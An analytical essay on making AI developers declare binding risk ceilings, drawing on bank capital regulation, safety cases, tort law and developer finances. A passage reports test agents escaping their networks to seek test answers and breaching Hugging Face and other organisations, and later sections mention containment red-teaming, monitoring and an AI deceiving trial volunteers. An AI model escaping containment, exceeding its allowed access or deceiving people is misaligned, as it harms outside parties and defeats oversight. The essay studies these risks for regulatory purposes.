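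Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. The company accepts that a misbehaving model could undermine that work. The Basel Committee required banks to give control of their risk estimates to a unit independent of the traders. An AI developer can hardly meet that standard if the model it is assessing helps to write the tests.

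### From a test result to a sum of money

To turn a test result into a ceiling, a developer has to estimate at least five things: whether the model has the ability that the test suggests, who could get access to the model, how many of those people would try to do harm, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. The table below illustrates these estimates with invented figures for a cyberattack on an essential service.

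| Step | What the developer has to estimate | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Chance that the model can do in practice what it did in the test | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Access | Hostile groups that get past the safeguards in a year | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Attempt | Share of those groups that attempt such an attack | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Success | Share of attempts that succeed if the model has the ability | 1% | 5% | 25% |
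| Damage | Cost of a successful attack | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |

Multiplying the middle values gives 0.03 successful attacks a year, or about one every 33 years. At $1 billion each, the average damage is $30 million a year. It would be $16,000 a year with all five low values and $56 billion with all five high values.

The five estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The average damage then has a 90 percent chance of lying between about $0.8 million and $1.1 billion a year. The upper figure is still more than 1,400 times the lower one. The real range is probably wider, because the errors are probably not independent. A model that was more capable than expected would also help attackers evade safeguards,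 succeed more often and do more damage.

A ceiling depends on rare losses rather than the average. Suppose the penalty leads the developer to choose a ceiling it has a 1 percent chance of breaching in a year, and the damage from each attack varies over the range in the table. With middle values for everything else, the developer would declare about $1.8 billion. If only 1 percent of attempts succeeded, the yearly chance of any successful attack would be 0.6 percent, so the developer would declare zero. If 25 percent succeeded, it would declare about $8 billion. An honest ceiling could therefore fall anywhere in this range, because nobody can measure the success rate well.

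The developer is well placed to estimate what its models can do and how easily an attacker could get them to help, because it has the test results and can see how often people get past its filters. Intelligence agencies probably know more about who would attempt an attack. A hospital or an electricity company knows more about its own defences and the harm a shutdown would do. The main argument for letting a firm set its own risk ceiling is that it knows its risks best, but for misuse by outsiders this is true of only some of the factors. The argument is stronger for accidents caused by the developer's own AI agents, because they don't depend on an outsider deciding to do harm and the developer controls the systems in which the agents run.

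### The record of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's view of Astra's abilities changed within a month. On August 7, 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the model would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. By August 18 it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

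OpenAI deserves some credit for raising the possibility early. But its statement that it could not rule out the Critical level would have been correct whatever the later tests showed. If it had instead given a probability, such as 30 or 80 percent, for each new model, outsiders could gradually have learned how good its judgement was.

Independent testers have trouble measuring capability too. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR produced three incompatible figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. Measuring capability is the first step in estimating how much damage a model could do, so that estimate starts from an uncertain figure.

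The most revealing incidents happened during tests that developers believed they had contained. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the agents escaped from their networks while looking for answers to a test. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. CNA also mentions a report that an OpenAI model breached an Australian health system database.

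If these developers had declared ceilings at the start of July, they would probably have set the ceiling for harm to outsiders from a model under test close to zero, because they thought such a model could not reach anyone. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should not have been so confident. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems) alone. Evidence of harm can also arrive late. In Anthropic's case, a count of publicly known incidents in June would have missed breaches that had begun in April.

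These incidents were near misses, which did limited harm but showed that much larger harm was possible. None is known to have done damage on the scale that a ceiling is meant to limit, and none would have breached a ceiling of $2 billion. They cast doubt on the developers' beliefs about containment but don't show how bad the worst case would be.

They also show that a ceiling should cover more than released models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already defines systemic risk to include severe harm from developing, storing or using its most advanced models. A ceiling that covered only released models would have left out the Hugging Face incident.

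Developers that rely on written tests could overstate some risks, as banks did in calm markets. METR's comparison of frameworks cites OpenAI's finding that, before it added safeguards, models such as deep research were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. But in a randomised trial of novices working in a biology laboratory, models from mid-2025 did not clearly provide the help many people had feared. A model that answers written questions well may be much less useful to somebody who has never handled the equipment.

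A model may have a real effect even if a trial doesn't detect one. Suppose 5 percent of novices succeed at a task without a model and 10 percent succeed with one. A trial with 100 people in each group would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A trial of novices also can't measure how much a model would help a trained scientist, and newer models may help novices more than the one tested.

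### Why experience cannot soon check a ceiling

Suppose each developer declares a ceiling that it has a 0.5 percent chance of breaching in a year, the probability that Solvency II uses for insurers. An accurate ceiling would then be breached once in 200 developer-years. With five frontier developers, that means one breach in 40 years. If the ceilings were too low, the regulator might still see nothing wrong for a long time:

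| True yearly chance of a breach per developer | Expected breaches among five developers in ten years | Chance of no breach in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (as declared) | 0.25 | 78% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 2.5% | 1.25 | 28% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 8% |

Even if breaches were five times as likely as the developers claimed, five developers would together have a 28 percent chance of going ten years without one. A regulator would need about 600 developer-years without a breach, or 120 years of data from five developers, to be 95 percent confident that breaches were no more frequent than declared.

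The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same and that developers' records are independent of each other, and neither is likely. AI agents are improving so quickly that a ten-year record would mostly describe models no longer in use. Developers train their models in similar ways, so the records of five developers may provide little more evidence than those of one or two.

A breach would change a regulator's beliefs much more than a decade without one. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that each of the five developers faces a 5 percent yearly risk of a breach, and a nine-in-ten chance that each faces the 0.5 percent it declared. A breach in the first year would be about nine times as likely under the higher risk, so it should raise the regulator's probability for that risk from one in ten to about one in two. But the regulator would learn this only after the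 kind of disaster that the ceiling was meant to prevent.

### What a regulator could check instead

Other dangerous industries have also had few accidents to learn from. Nuclear power and aviation use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers write them too. The developer states its claim, argues for it step by step and supplies evidence for each step. An independent reviewer then assumes that the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. OpenAI has since added safety cases to its own process.

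In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if a system has a chance of one in ten million or more each year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Experience could not confirm that a system's risk is below that threshold, but a reviewer could examine the claims supporting that conclusion. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause a catastrophe, even allowing for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, after which the developer would have to write a new case. The case must also explain why following the developer's safety framework would keep the risk acceptable, which a report that the developer has followed the framework does not have to do.

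Practitioners in other industries mostly consider safety cases effective, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for this. Critics argue that safety cases can create false assurance, because adequate ones are hard to write and review. Both tasks would get harder as models become more capable, because developers could no longer argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of models strong enough to do such harm.

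A regulator could also ask developers to forecast events that happen often. For instance, a developer might claim that its filters stop 98 percent of attempts to misuse a model. If that were true, about 20 of every 1,000 attempts by independent testers should get through. If 45 did, the claim would almost certainly be wrong, and the regulator would know within weeks instead of decades.

Containment can be tested in the same way. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they have been isolated from. It could predict how often they would succeed, and outsiders could repeat the exercise. OpenAI also now monitors all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools. A regulator could stage harmless imitations of forbidden behaviour and count how many the monitors missed. These checks would have to continue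 after a model is approved, because a developer under pressure would be tempted to cut back on monitoring. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power.

A developer that was repeatedly wrong about these things would deserve little trust when it declared a worst case. Good forecasts would be weaker evidence that its ceiling was accurate, just as a bank can pass its backtest and still misjudge a crash. The checks would also mostly concern capability and access. In the earlier illustration, knowing that both were exactly at their middle values would narrow the 90 percent range for average damage from $0.8 million to $1.1 billion down to about $1.2 million to $760 million. Most of the uncertainty would remain, because it comes from what attackers would do and how much damage would follow.

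In a stress test, bank supervisors can give every bank the same hypothetical economic crisis and ask it to estimate its losses. An AI regulator could likewise give every developer the same assumptions about attackers, defences and the cost of damage, and ask it to estimate only what its model could do and who could get access to it. Differences between two developers' ceilings would then reflect their models and safeguards instead of their guesses about the outside world. However, if the shared assumptions were too optimistic, all the ceilings would be too low.

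## What penalty would make a declared ceiling binding

Even if every developer made the same assumptions about attackers and defences, each would still need a reason to report honestly on its own models. The pre-commitment approach uses a penalty to provide that reason. Suppose for now that a developer can always pay the penalty, since its ability to pay a very large one is a separate problem. The regulator still has to decide how large the penalty should be and what should trigger it.

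### One rate for every firm

A firm facing a fixed penalty rate accepts a chance of a breach equal to its cost of capital divided by that rate. The regulator controls only the rate. Suppose three developers have identical models, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of doing more than $2 billion of damage. Each time the amount doubles, the chance falls to a quarter. With a penalty rate of 10, their ceilings depend on what they pay for capital:

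| Cost of capital | Chance of a breach the developer accepts | Ceiling it declares | Rate that would make it declare $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | $2.8 billion | 5 |
| 10% | 1% | $2.0 billion | 10 |
| 20% | 2% | $1.4 billion | 20 |

The three companies are equally dangerous, but one declares twice as much as another. To get $2 billion from each, the regulator would need to set a different rate for each. The regulator might find out what interest a company pays on its loans, but the company's cost of capital also depends on the return its owners expect and the projects it gives up by leaving money idle.

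The right rate also depends on what a firm could gain by taking a risk. Suppose a new model adds two percentage points to the chance of doing $1 billion of damage beyond the ceiling. The expected harm is $20 million and the expected fine is $200 million. A developer whose model would create $100 million of value drops it, although the benefit is five times the expected harm. Another developer expects to earn $300 million merely by taking customers from a rival, and goes ahead. A higher rate would stop the second release but also more releases like the first, and a lower rate would allow more of both. To set the right rate, the regulator would have to know where each developer's profits come from.

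Kupiec and O'Brien, the economists who devised pre-commitment, came to accept this problem. Their 1998 paper, *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy*, simulates four banks with different lending opportunities. It studies capital requirements and insurance premiums instead of fines, but the regulator faces the same difficulty. If the regulator knew every bank's opportunities, the best capital requirements would be 15.4 percent of risky assets for banks A and C, 24.7 percent for B and 35.1 percent for D, each with its own premium.

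They then assumed that the regulator knew the four types of bank but not which bank was which. If it offered all four sets of terms and let the banks choose, every bank would claim to be type A, whose terms combined the lowest capital requirement with a low premium. The best terms that no bank could exploit were the same for everyone, a capital requirement of 35.1 percent and no premium, because the regulator had to treat every bank like the one that needed the strictest rule. The banks' total economic value fell from 223.57 to 211.28, in unspecified units. Real regulators know less than this one did, because they don't have a list of the possible types.

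Parkinson reports that Kupiec and O'Brien also concluded that a simple fine proportional to a bank's excess trading losses would not reliably make it commit enough capital. These economists met at a conference whose proceedings appeared as the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Financial Services at the Crossroads* (1998). In the proceedings, the New York Fed's president called the failure of one-size-fits-all capital rules perhaps the conference's most significant theme.

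### A menu of penalties

Kobayakawa proposed letting each bank choose from a menu of contracts that each pair an amount of capital with a penalty rate. The 1995 proposal was already a menu in a sense, because a bank's fines depended on the commitment it chose, and Prescott analysed it that way when he compared its fines with the best possible schedules. Kobayakawa's proposal differs by letting the penalty rate vary too.

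He gives no numbers and doesn't say which contract should carry the higher penalty rate, but the idea is easiest to see if it is the one with less capital. Suppose developer A has a 1 percent chance a year of doing more than $1 billion of damage and developer B has a 4 percent chance. For both, the chance again falls to a quarter when the amount of damage doubles, and capital costs 10 percent. At a uniform penalty rate of 10, A would declare $1 billion and B would declare $2 billion.

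The regulator would like B to hold $3 billion. A uniform rate of 22.5 would achieve that, but it would also push A up to $1.5 billion. Instead, the regulator offers two contracts, with these expected yearly costs:

| Contract | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion of capital, penalty rate 20 | $100 million for capital + $200 million in fines = $300 million | $100 million + $800 million = $900 million |
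| $3 billion of capital, penalty rate 5 | $300 million + $17 million = $317 million | $300 million + $67 million = $367 million |

Developer A chooses the contract with the small reserve and the high penalty rate because it expects to pay the penalty rarely. Developer B would pay too much under that contract, so it chooses the one with the large reserve. The regulator learns from their choices which developer is riskier, without inspecting either.

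Kobayakawa finds that a menu is often unnecessary. If the riskier bank is more likely to suffer a loss of any given size, as B is here, a single rate is enough to make it hold more capital than the safer one, though not necessarily as much as the regulator wants. The menu helps most when the riskier bank is more likely to have small losses but the safer one is more likely to have enormous losses, because a high single rate would make the safer bank hold more capital. If the pattern is reversed, a low single rate would make the safer bank hold more, and a menu is no better than setting one rate high enough.

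Parkinson objects that the regulator can write a menu that sorts firms correctly only if it already knows their opportunities and capital costs. In the example, suppose A actually pays 5 percent for capital and B pays 20 percent. Under any contract, B's capital costs and expected fines would then both be four times A's, so the two developers would rank every possible contract in the same order. Offered the two contracts in the table, both would choose the $3 billion reserve, and no other menu could separate them either.

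Kobayakawa accepts that the regulator would need extensive information about banks' risks, and he sees the menu as a complement to ordinary monitoring. For AI, monitoring might be the more practical solution, because there are only a few frontier developers and a regulator could set a rate for each after examining its finances and models. But the more the regulator has to learn to set the rate, the less it gains from asking the developer to declare a ceiling.

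### Managers who do not pay the fine

A penalty rate high enough to deter the company can still fail to deter the people who run it. Suppose a release would earn $10 million but carry a 2 percent chance of a $1 billion fine. Shareholders would lose $10 million on average. But an executive who would get a $5 million bonus for releasing first, and pay none of the fine, would still want to go ahead.

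Daripa and Varotto think shareholders in large banks have limited control over managers' decisions about risk. In Britain, an investor rarely held more than 2 or 3 percent of a bank's shares, and even relatively large investors had hardly any influence on daily risk-taking. A manager who lost his job after a disaster could usually find another. Raising the fine would give shareholders more reason to control him, but they might not be able to.

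Their remedy, which Parkinson took up, was to return the bank to inflexible capital rules for a probation period after a breach. A manager who enjoys taking risks would lose some freedom, so he would have a personal reason to avoid a breach even if he never paid a fine. But the threat works only if he expects to stay for some time and cares about what happens later.

A research leader at an AI company who expects the race for advanced AI to be over in two years, or who could move to a rival next month, has little to fear from three years of probation. The company could hold back part of his pay for several years and cancel it after a breach. This would reduce the benefit of leaving, but would not help much if he cares more about being first than about money. A founder with a large shareholding would already bear part of any fine, though he might also be the person most determined to win.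 Parkinson argues that internal controls are the only realistic solution to such conflicts. For a developer, that might mean giving someone outside the research team the power to stop a release.

### Five forms of penalty

A regulator does not have to rely on fines. The figures below are invented, but they show how differently five penalties could affect a developer that has breached its ceiling:

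| Penalty | What it might cost | How it could misfire in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | $5 billion for an excess of $500 million at a rate of 10 | Takes money the developer needs to repair the fault |
| Higher future requirement | $1.2 billion, if it must hold an extra $4 billion for three years at 10 percent | Carries little weight with a developer that thinks the race will soon be over |
| Limit on activity | $2.5 billion, if it must withdraw a model that earns $10 billion a year for three months | Cuts off customers who depend on the model, and cannot recall published weights |
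| Public disclosure | $25 billion of share value, if the shares of a $500 billion company fall by 5 percent | May advertise how capable the model is |
| Personal liability | An executive's bonus, savings or career | Gives executives a reason not to learn about dangers |

Fines are the only penalty in the table that automatically increases with the excess over the ceiling. The others can be severe, but a developer that has already passed its ceiling may face no further penalty for letting the damage grow. Regulators could make a suspension longer or a capital requirement higher after a larger breach, but they would need a scale that developers could know in advance.

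Limits on activity have an advantage over fines when managers care most about being first. A six-month ban on training larger models would directly delay a developer, but it would also help competitors, including any that took less care. A regulator might also hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals and banks used every day, so the threat would be more believable if it applied only to new models and new customers.

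The banks in the New York Clearing House pilot preferred disclosure as the only penalty. Kobayakawa accepted that this might work if other market participants had enough information to judge how risky the bank was, and if their reaction imposed a penalty of the right size. Investors in AI companies do not clearly meet either condition. They know less about the models than the developers do, and they buy shares for the expected profit. If a model broke into a well-defended network, some investors might fear lawsuits, while others might conclude that the model was better than its rivals.

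Disclosure would also add less for AI than for banks. A bank could lose more in a quarter than the maximum it had declared without outsiders noticing, so an announcement would tell them something new. Most people would already know about an AI accident that did $3 billion of damage. Publishing the declared ceiling beforehand might be more useful, because journalists and investors could then see how far the damage exceeded it.

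Personal liability would penalize the executive who would otherwise be risking shareholders' money. If it applied only to executives who override safety findings, as the Common Dreams article proposes, it could tempt them to commission fewer tests or keep bad results out of writing. Requiring certain tests and a record of their results would reduce that temptation. An individual's wealth is also far smaller than a $2 billion ceiling, so personal liability could supplement a fine but not replace it.

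Parkinson's hybrid also rewarded banks that avoided a breach by letting them keep holding less capital. Developers could likewise earn a lower requirement after several good years. However, a developer with dangerous models would usually have them too, because disasters are rare.

### What counts as a breach

A penalty also needs a trigger that both sides understand in advance. Suppose a developer has declared a ceiling of $1 billion a year. In November, criminals use its model to shut down a chain of hospitals. The hospitals spend $300 million on repairs and lose $600 million of income, and their patients suffer injuries that courts later value at $500 million.

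If only repairs count, the damage is well below the ceiling. Adding lost income brings it to $900 million, still below the ceiling. If injuries count too, the total is $1.4 billion and the developer owes a fine of $4 billion at a rate of 10. The $1 billion figure in California's SB 53 refers to damage to or loss of property, so much of this harm might fall outside it. A developer that knew injuries did not count would have little reason to include them in its estimate.

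Whether a developer exceeds its ceiling also depends on the period in which damage is counted. If half of the $1.4 billion in damage arose after December 31, the developer would be $300 million below its ceiling in both years. The regulator could prevent this by assigning all the damage to the year in which the attack began. But it would then have to keep each year's account open for a long time, and could not be sure that a developer had stayed within its ceiling until well after the developer had declared the next one.

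Deciding who caused the damage is harder still. If the criminals used models from two developers with the same ceiling, there are at least three ways to divide the responsibility:

| Rule | Damage counted against each developer | Fine for each at a rate of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each answers for all of it | $1.4 billion | $4 billion |
| They share it equally | $700 million | None |
| Each answers for what its model added, if the attack would otherwise have done $1.2 billion of damage | $200 million | None |

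The first rule charges the developers a combined $8 billion. Under the second, harm falls outside the ceilings merely because the criminals used more than one model. The third gives each developer a reason to reduce the help its own model provides, but nobody can observe what the criminals would have done without that help. SB 53 has a simpler rule for models combined with other software, which excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute. That avoids dividing the damage, but large penalties would depend on how "materially" is interpreted.

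Insurers often send independent assessors after a large loss, and a regulator could do the same to estimate the harm the model caused, if the law gave the assessors access to the developer's records. The developer has the usage records needed to trace the attack, but with $4 billion at stake it has a reason to find that its model played no part. The hospitals know what they lost but may exaggerate it to get more compensation. A court could hear both sides but might take years to decide. The assessors could publish a provisional figure within months and correct it later, and the developer would pay part of the fine based on the provisional figure.

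### Penalties that discourage reporting

A developer that monitors its models closely will discover more of the harm they do, so it may prefer to monitor less if every discovery brings a fine. Suppose a developer learns that its model has done $50 million of damage above the ceiling, and nobody else has noticed. If the fine is 10 times the excess damage, the developer would owe $500 million if it reported the damage. If it stays silent and has a 20 percent chance of being caught, the expected fine is only $100 million.

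To make reporting worthwhile, the regulator would have to add a fine of at least $2 billion for concealment, so that the expected cost of hiding an incident, a 20 percent chance of paying $2.5 billion, equals the certain $500 million for reporting it. If the regulator halved the fine for developers that came forward, an extra $750 million for concealment would be enough. With the same discount but only a 5 percent chance of being caught, the extra fine would have to be $4.5 billion. Rewards for employees who report concealed incidents would help by raising the chance of detection.

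These calculations apply only to harm the developer knows about. A developer that avoids finding out about harm has nothing to conceal, so a fine for concealment would not affect it. The regulator would have to require a minimum level of monitoring and test whether the monitoring works, for example with staged incidents. It could also offer a lower penalty rate to developers with good monitoring, but not so low that they lost the incentive to prevent harm.

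### Punitive damages for near misses

A fine for exceeding a ceiling does not cover a near miss, because the damage stays below the ceiling. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes punitive damages, which are damages beyond what the victims lost, for such cases in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Because no court can order compensation after a disaster that destroys the developer or the legal system, he would have developers pay for the risk of that disaster when a related but smaller harm comes to court. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would not require either.

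One of his examples is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and some become ill. They can sue for their injuries. But the case also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and a system with the same fault that was more capable or harder to detect might have caused a catastrophe.

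In its simplest form, the calculation spreads the expected harm that courts could never make good over the cases they can hear:

punitive damages = expected harm beyond compensation / probability of a case that reaches court

Suppose that when the developer released the system, it should have known of a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion. If there was a 10 percent chance that the fault would first appear in a case like the drug trial, the punitive damages should be $10 billion, in addition to compensation for the patients. Before release, the developer would then face an expected penalty of $1 billion, equal to the expected harm, and would have a reason to spend up to that amount on removing the risk.

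Weil would impose the largest awards where the precautions that would have prevented a small harm would also have reduced the risk of a catastrophe. A developer could prevent a chatbot from insulting customers without making a catastrophe any less likely, so an insult should not bring a large award. Stopping a system from deceiving its supervisors would make both kinds of harm less likely.

One objection is that somebody still has to estimate the chance of a harm that never happened. In the example, the punitive damages would be $100 million if the chance of catastrophe was one in a million, and $100 billion if it was one in a thousand. A jury would hear experts defend both figures, with no record of past catastrophes to help it choose. The same uncertainty makes a declared ceiling hard to check.

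Weil replies that any policy for catastrophic risk depends on such an estimate, even if unstated, and that awarding nothing treats the risk as zero. The court would also know how the system had failed and what the developer had known about it, which a regulator does not know before release. This is a good argument for counting the risk, but it does not make a particular award accurate. A developer that expects juries to disagree by a factor of a thousand may pay more attention to finding a favorable court than to removing the fault.

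Punitive damages this large also face a legal obstacle. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the patients in the example received $200 million, the punitive damages would be 50 times the compensation. Legislation could create a separate charge for near misses, though it would raise many of the same questions about fairness.

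A court could use a declared ceiling as a starting point, since a developer that had declared a worst case of $50 billion could hardly argue later that its system was incapable of such damage. But this use would give developers another reason to declare as low a ceiling as possible. Large awards would also discourage reporting. The public knows about several of the near misses of 2026 because the developers disclosed them, and they might have been less open if each disclosure could have cost them $10 billion.

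### Penalties based on test results

Harm is rare and slow to count, so a regulator might base the penalty on tests instead. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* examines when such a scheme could keep every non-compliant developer out of the market without driving away any that comply. In its model, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which sets how much it can earn for each test result. Developers that break the rules should expect to earn no more than the fee, and those that follow them should expect to earn more.

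The paper proves that this is possible only for rules that meet two conditions. If two sets of results both break the rule, any random mixture of them must break it too. The forbidden results must also include their boundary, so a model exactly on the boundary fails. Mathematicians call a set of probability distributions with these properties a credal set.

Suppose the rule requires a model to refuse at least 94 percent of dangerous requests about computer hacking and the same share of those about biology. One model refuses 99 percent of the hacking requests but only 90 percent of the biology requests, and another does the reverse. Both models fail, but a developer that sends each request to one of the two at random refuses 94.5 percent of both kinds, so the mixture passes.

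Suppose the fee is $15 million. To keep the two failing models out, the regulator must ensure that neither has expected earnings above $15 million under any licence. The mixture's expected earnings are the average of theirs, so they cannot exceed $15 million either, and a developer that follows the rule stays out. Any licence generous enough to bring the mixture in would also be profitable in expectation for at least one of the failing models.

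In a simulation, a developer mixed three forbidden patterns of results equally. It received a profitable licence when the regulator compared the mixture with each forbidden pattern separately, but not when the regulator also forbade every mixture of such patterns.

Checklists usually fail the paper's condition, because a developer breaks the rule by failing any one item. A ceiling with separate limits for damage and deaths is such a checklist. The regulator could replace it with one weighted total, but would have to decide how many dollars of damage count as much as one death. It could instead forbid all mixtures of forbidden results, but this would shut out some developers that comply. A limit on a single average, such as expected damage, meets the condition.

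The theorem assumes that developers know how their models will perform and care only about expected profit. It also applies only to results that a regulator can observe, so a licence can reward a developer for refusing dangerous requests but not for avoiding a catastrophe that the tests cannot detect.

### The fines now in law

Current fines for AI developers are small compared with the penalties that pre-commitment would need. The table compares these fines with the yearly revenue of two hypothetical developers, in euros for the EU and dollars for the states. One earns 500 million, roughly the threshold for the full California and New York duties, and the other earns 40 billion.

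| Law | Maximum fine | Share of revenue of 500 million | Share of revenue of 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% | 3%, or 11 days' revenue |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million for each violation | 0.2% | 0.0025%, or 13 minutes' revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.0025%, then 0.0075% |

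New York's act also has a rule that works more like a limit on activity. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement.

These laws punish failures such as not reporting an incident, and a developer that broke several duties could owe several fines. None of them punishes a developer for exceeding a declared amount of harm. A fine of $1 million may be enough to make a company publish a document that costs little to write, but it could not make a risk ceiling binding. If capital costs 10 percent a year, setting aside $10 million for a year costs as much as the fine, so a developer that had to set aside more would rather breach the requirement and pay, even if the fine were certain.

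The European maximum is much larger, but it does not grow with the damage. For the developer with revenue of €40 billion, it is €1.2 billion. That would be a penalty rate of 0.6 if the damage exceeded the ceiling by €2 billion, and 0.024 if it exceeded the ceiling by €50 billion. If the rate were constant at 1 or less, a developer that also had to compensate victims for harm below the ceiling would declare a ceiling of zero. At a rate of 10, the fines for the same two breaches would be €20 billion (half a year's revenue) and €500 billion (more than twelve years' revenue).

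## Whether developers could pay, and whether the penalty would be enforced

A developer with a yearly revenue of €40 billion could not pay a fine of €500 billion, and its owners would know this when they declared a ceiling. The company cannot be made to pay more than it is worth, which makes it "judgment-proof" above that amount, and victims bear the rest of the harm. Even a developer that could pay will give less weight to a penalty it expects the government to waive.

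### An illustration

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and, over the coming year, has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that does $50 billion of damage and a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster that does $5,000 billion. The expected harm is $0.5 billion from the accident and $5 billion from the disaster, or $5.5 billion in total. The owners would pay for the whole accident but only for the first $500 billion of the disaster. They expect to lose $0.5 billion from each, or $1 billion in total, and other people bear the remaining $4.5 billion of expected harm.

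Now suppose the developer has declared a ceiling of $20 billion. It must compensate its victims and also pay a fine on the damage above the ceiling:

| Penalty rate | Cost of the accident to the owners | Cost of the disaster to the owners | Expected cost for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | $50 billion | $500 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 1 | $80 billion | $500 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 10 | $350 billion | $500 billion | $4.0 billion |
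| 15 | $500 billion | $500 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 100 | $500 billion | $500 billion | $5.5 billion |

A higher rate increases what the accident would cost the owners, until it too would bankrupt the company, but it doesn't change what the disaster would cost them. At a rate of 15, the owners' total expected cost equals the total expected harm, but $5 billion of that cost comes from the accident and only $0.5 billion from the disaster, whereas the accident accounts for $0.5 billion of the expected harm and the disaster for $5 billion. The owners would therefore spend up to $5 billion on preventing the accident, ten times the harm avoided, and at most $0.5 billion on preventing the disaster, a tenth of the harm avoided.

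How much collateral can help depends on whose money it is. If the developer moves $50 billion of its own money into a trust, victims can be sure of payment, but the owners still have only $500 billion to lose. If a parent company pledges a further $200 billion, a disaster would cost the two companies $700 billion, and the parent has a reason to demand safeguards before it signs. Covering the whole disaster would take $4,500 billion of outside money, far more than insurers could supply.

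The government could also charge the developer while it is still solvent, as under Trout's indemnity. A yearly fee of $4.5 billion, equal to the expected harm that the owners do not bear, would take less than 1 percent of the company's value. If the fee ended once the developer removed the risk of the disaster, doing so would be worth $5 billion to the owners, the same as the expected harm avoided. Fines for skipping a required test, or damages for near misses, would also come due while the company could pay. But if the true chance of the disaster were 1 percent, the $4.5 billion fee would be only a tenth of what it should be.

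### Whether the largest developers are judgment-proof

Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that no AI company could cover the damage from a catastrophe by itself. His paper, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), compares such harms with Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

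Trout considers a much smaller liability of about $20 billion, roughly the most that a company can insure. He thinks it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay this, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups plausibly could not pay, and he was unsure about OpenAI. He had earlier treated developers' inability to pay damages as the industry's main problem, but concluded, to his surprise, that other problems, such as the race for market share, probably mattered more. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover a major accident.

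Trout's figures date from mid-2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. Its share offering of November 18, 2026 valued it at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar rights, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the prospectus as listing $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself sold about 956 million of the shares on offer, or $79 billion before fees at $83 each. A private sale was to raise another $26 billion. These sums total about $237 billion, minus whatever the company has spent since June.

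Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of 2026 was only $693 million, though its reported net loss of $80.7 billion makes its finances look much weaker. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains that $72.4 billion of the net loss came from revaluing notes that investors can exchange for shares, and similar instruments. These became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss.

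Much of the disagreement between Trout and Friedman comes from the size of the harm each has in mind:

| Damage | Where the figure comes from | Compared with Anthropic's $237 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | Trout's upper limit for commercial insurance | 8% |
| $125 billion | Friedman's comparison with Hurricane Katrina | 53% |
| $16 trillion | Friedman's comparison with the pandemic | About 67 times as much |

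Anthropic could now pay $20 billion, and perhaps the cost of a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, but no developer could pay for a pandemic. A ceiling of a few billion dollars would therefore be realistic for the richest developers, as long as the harm did not exceed it by too much.

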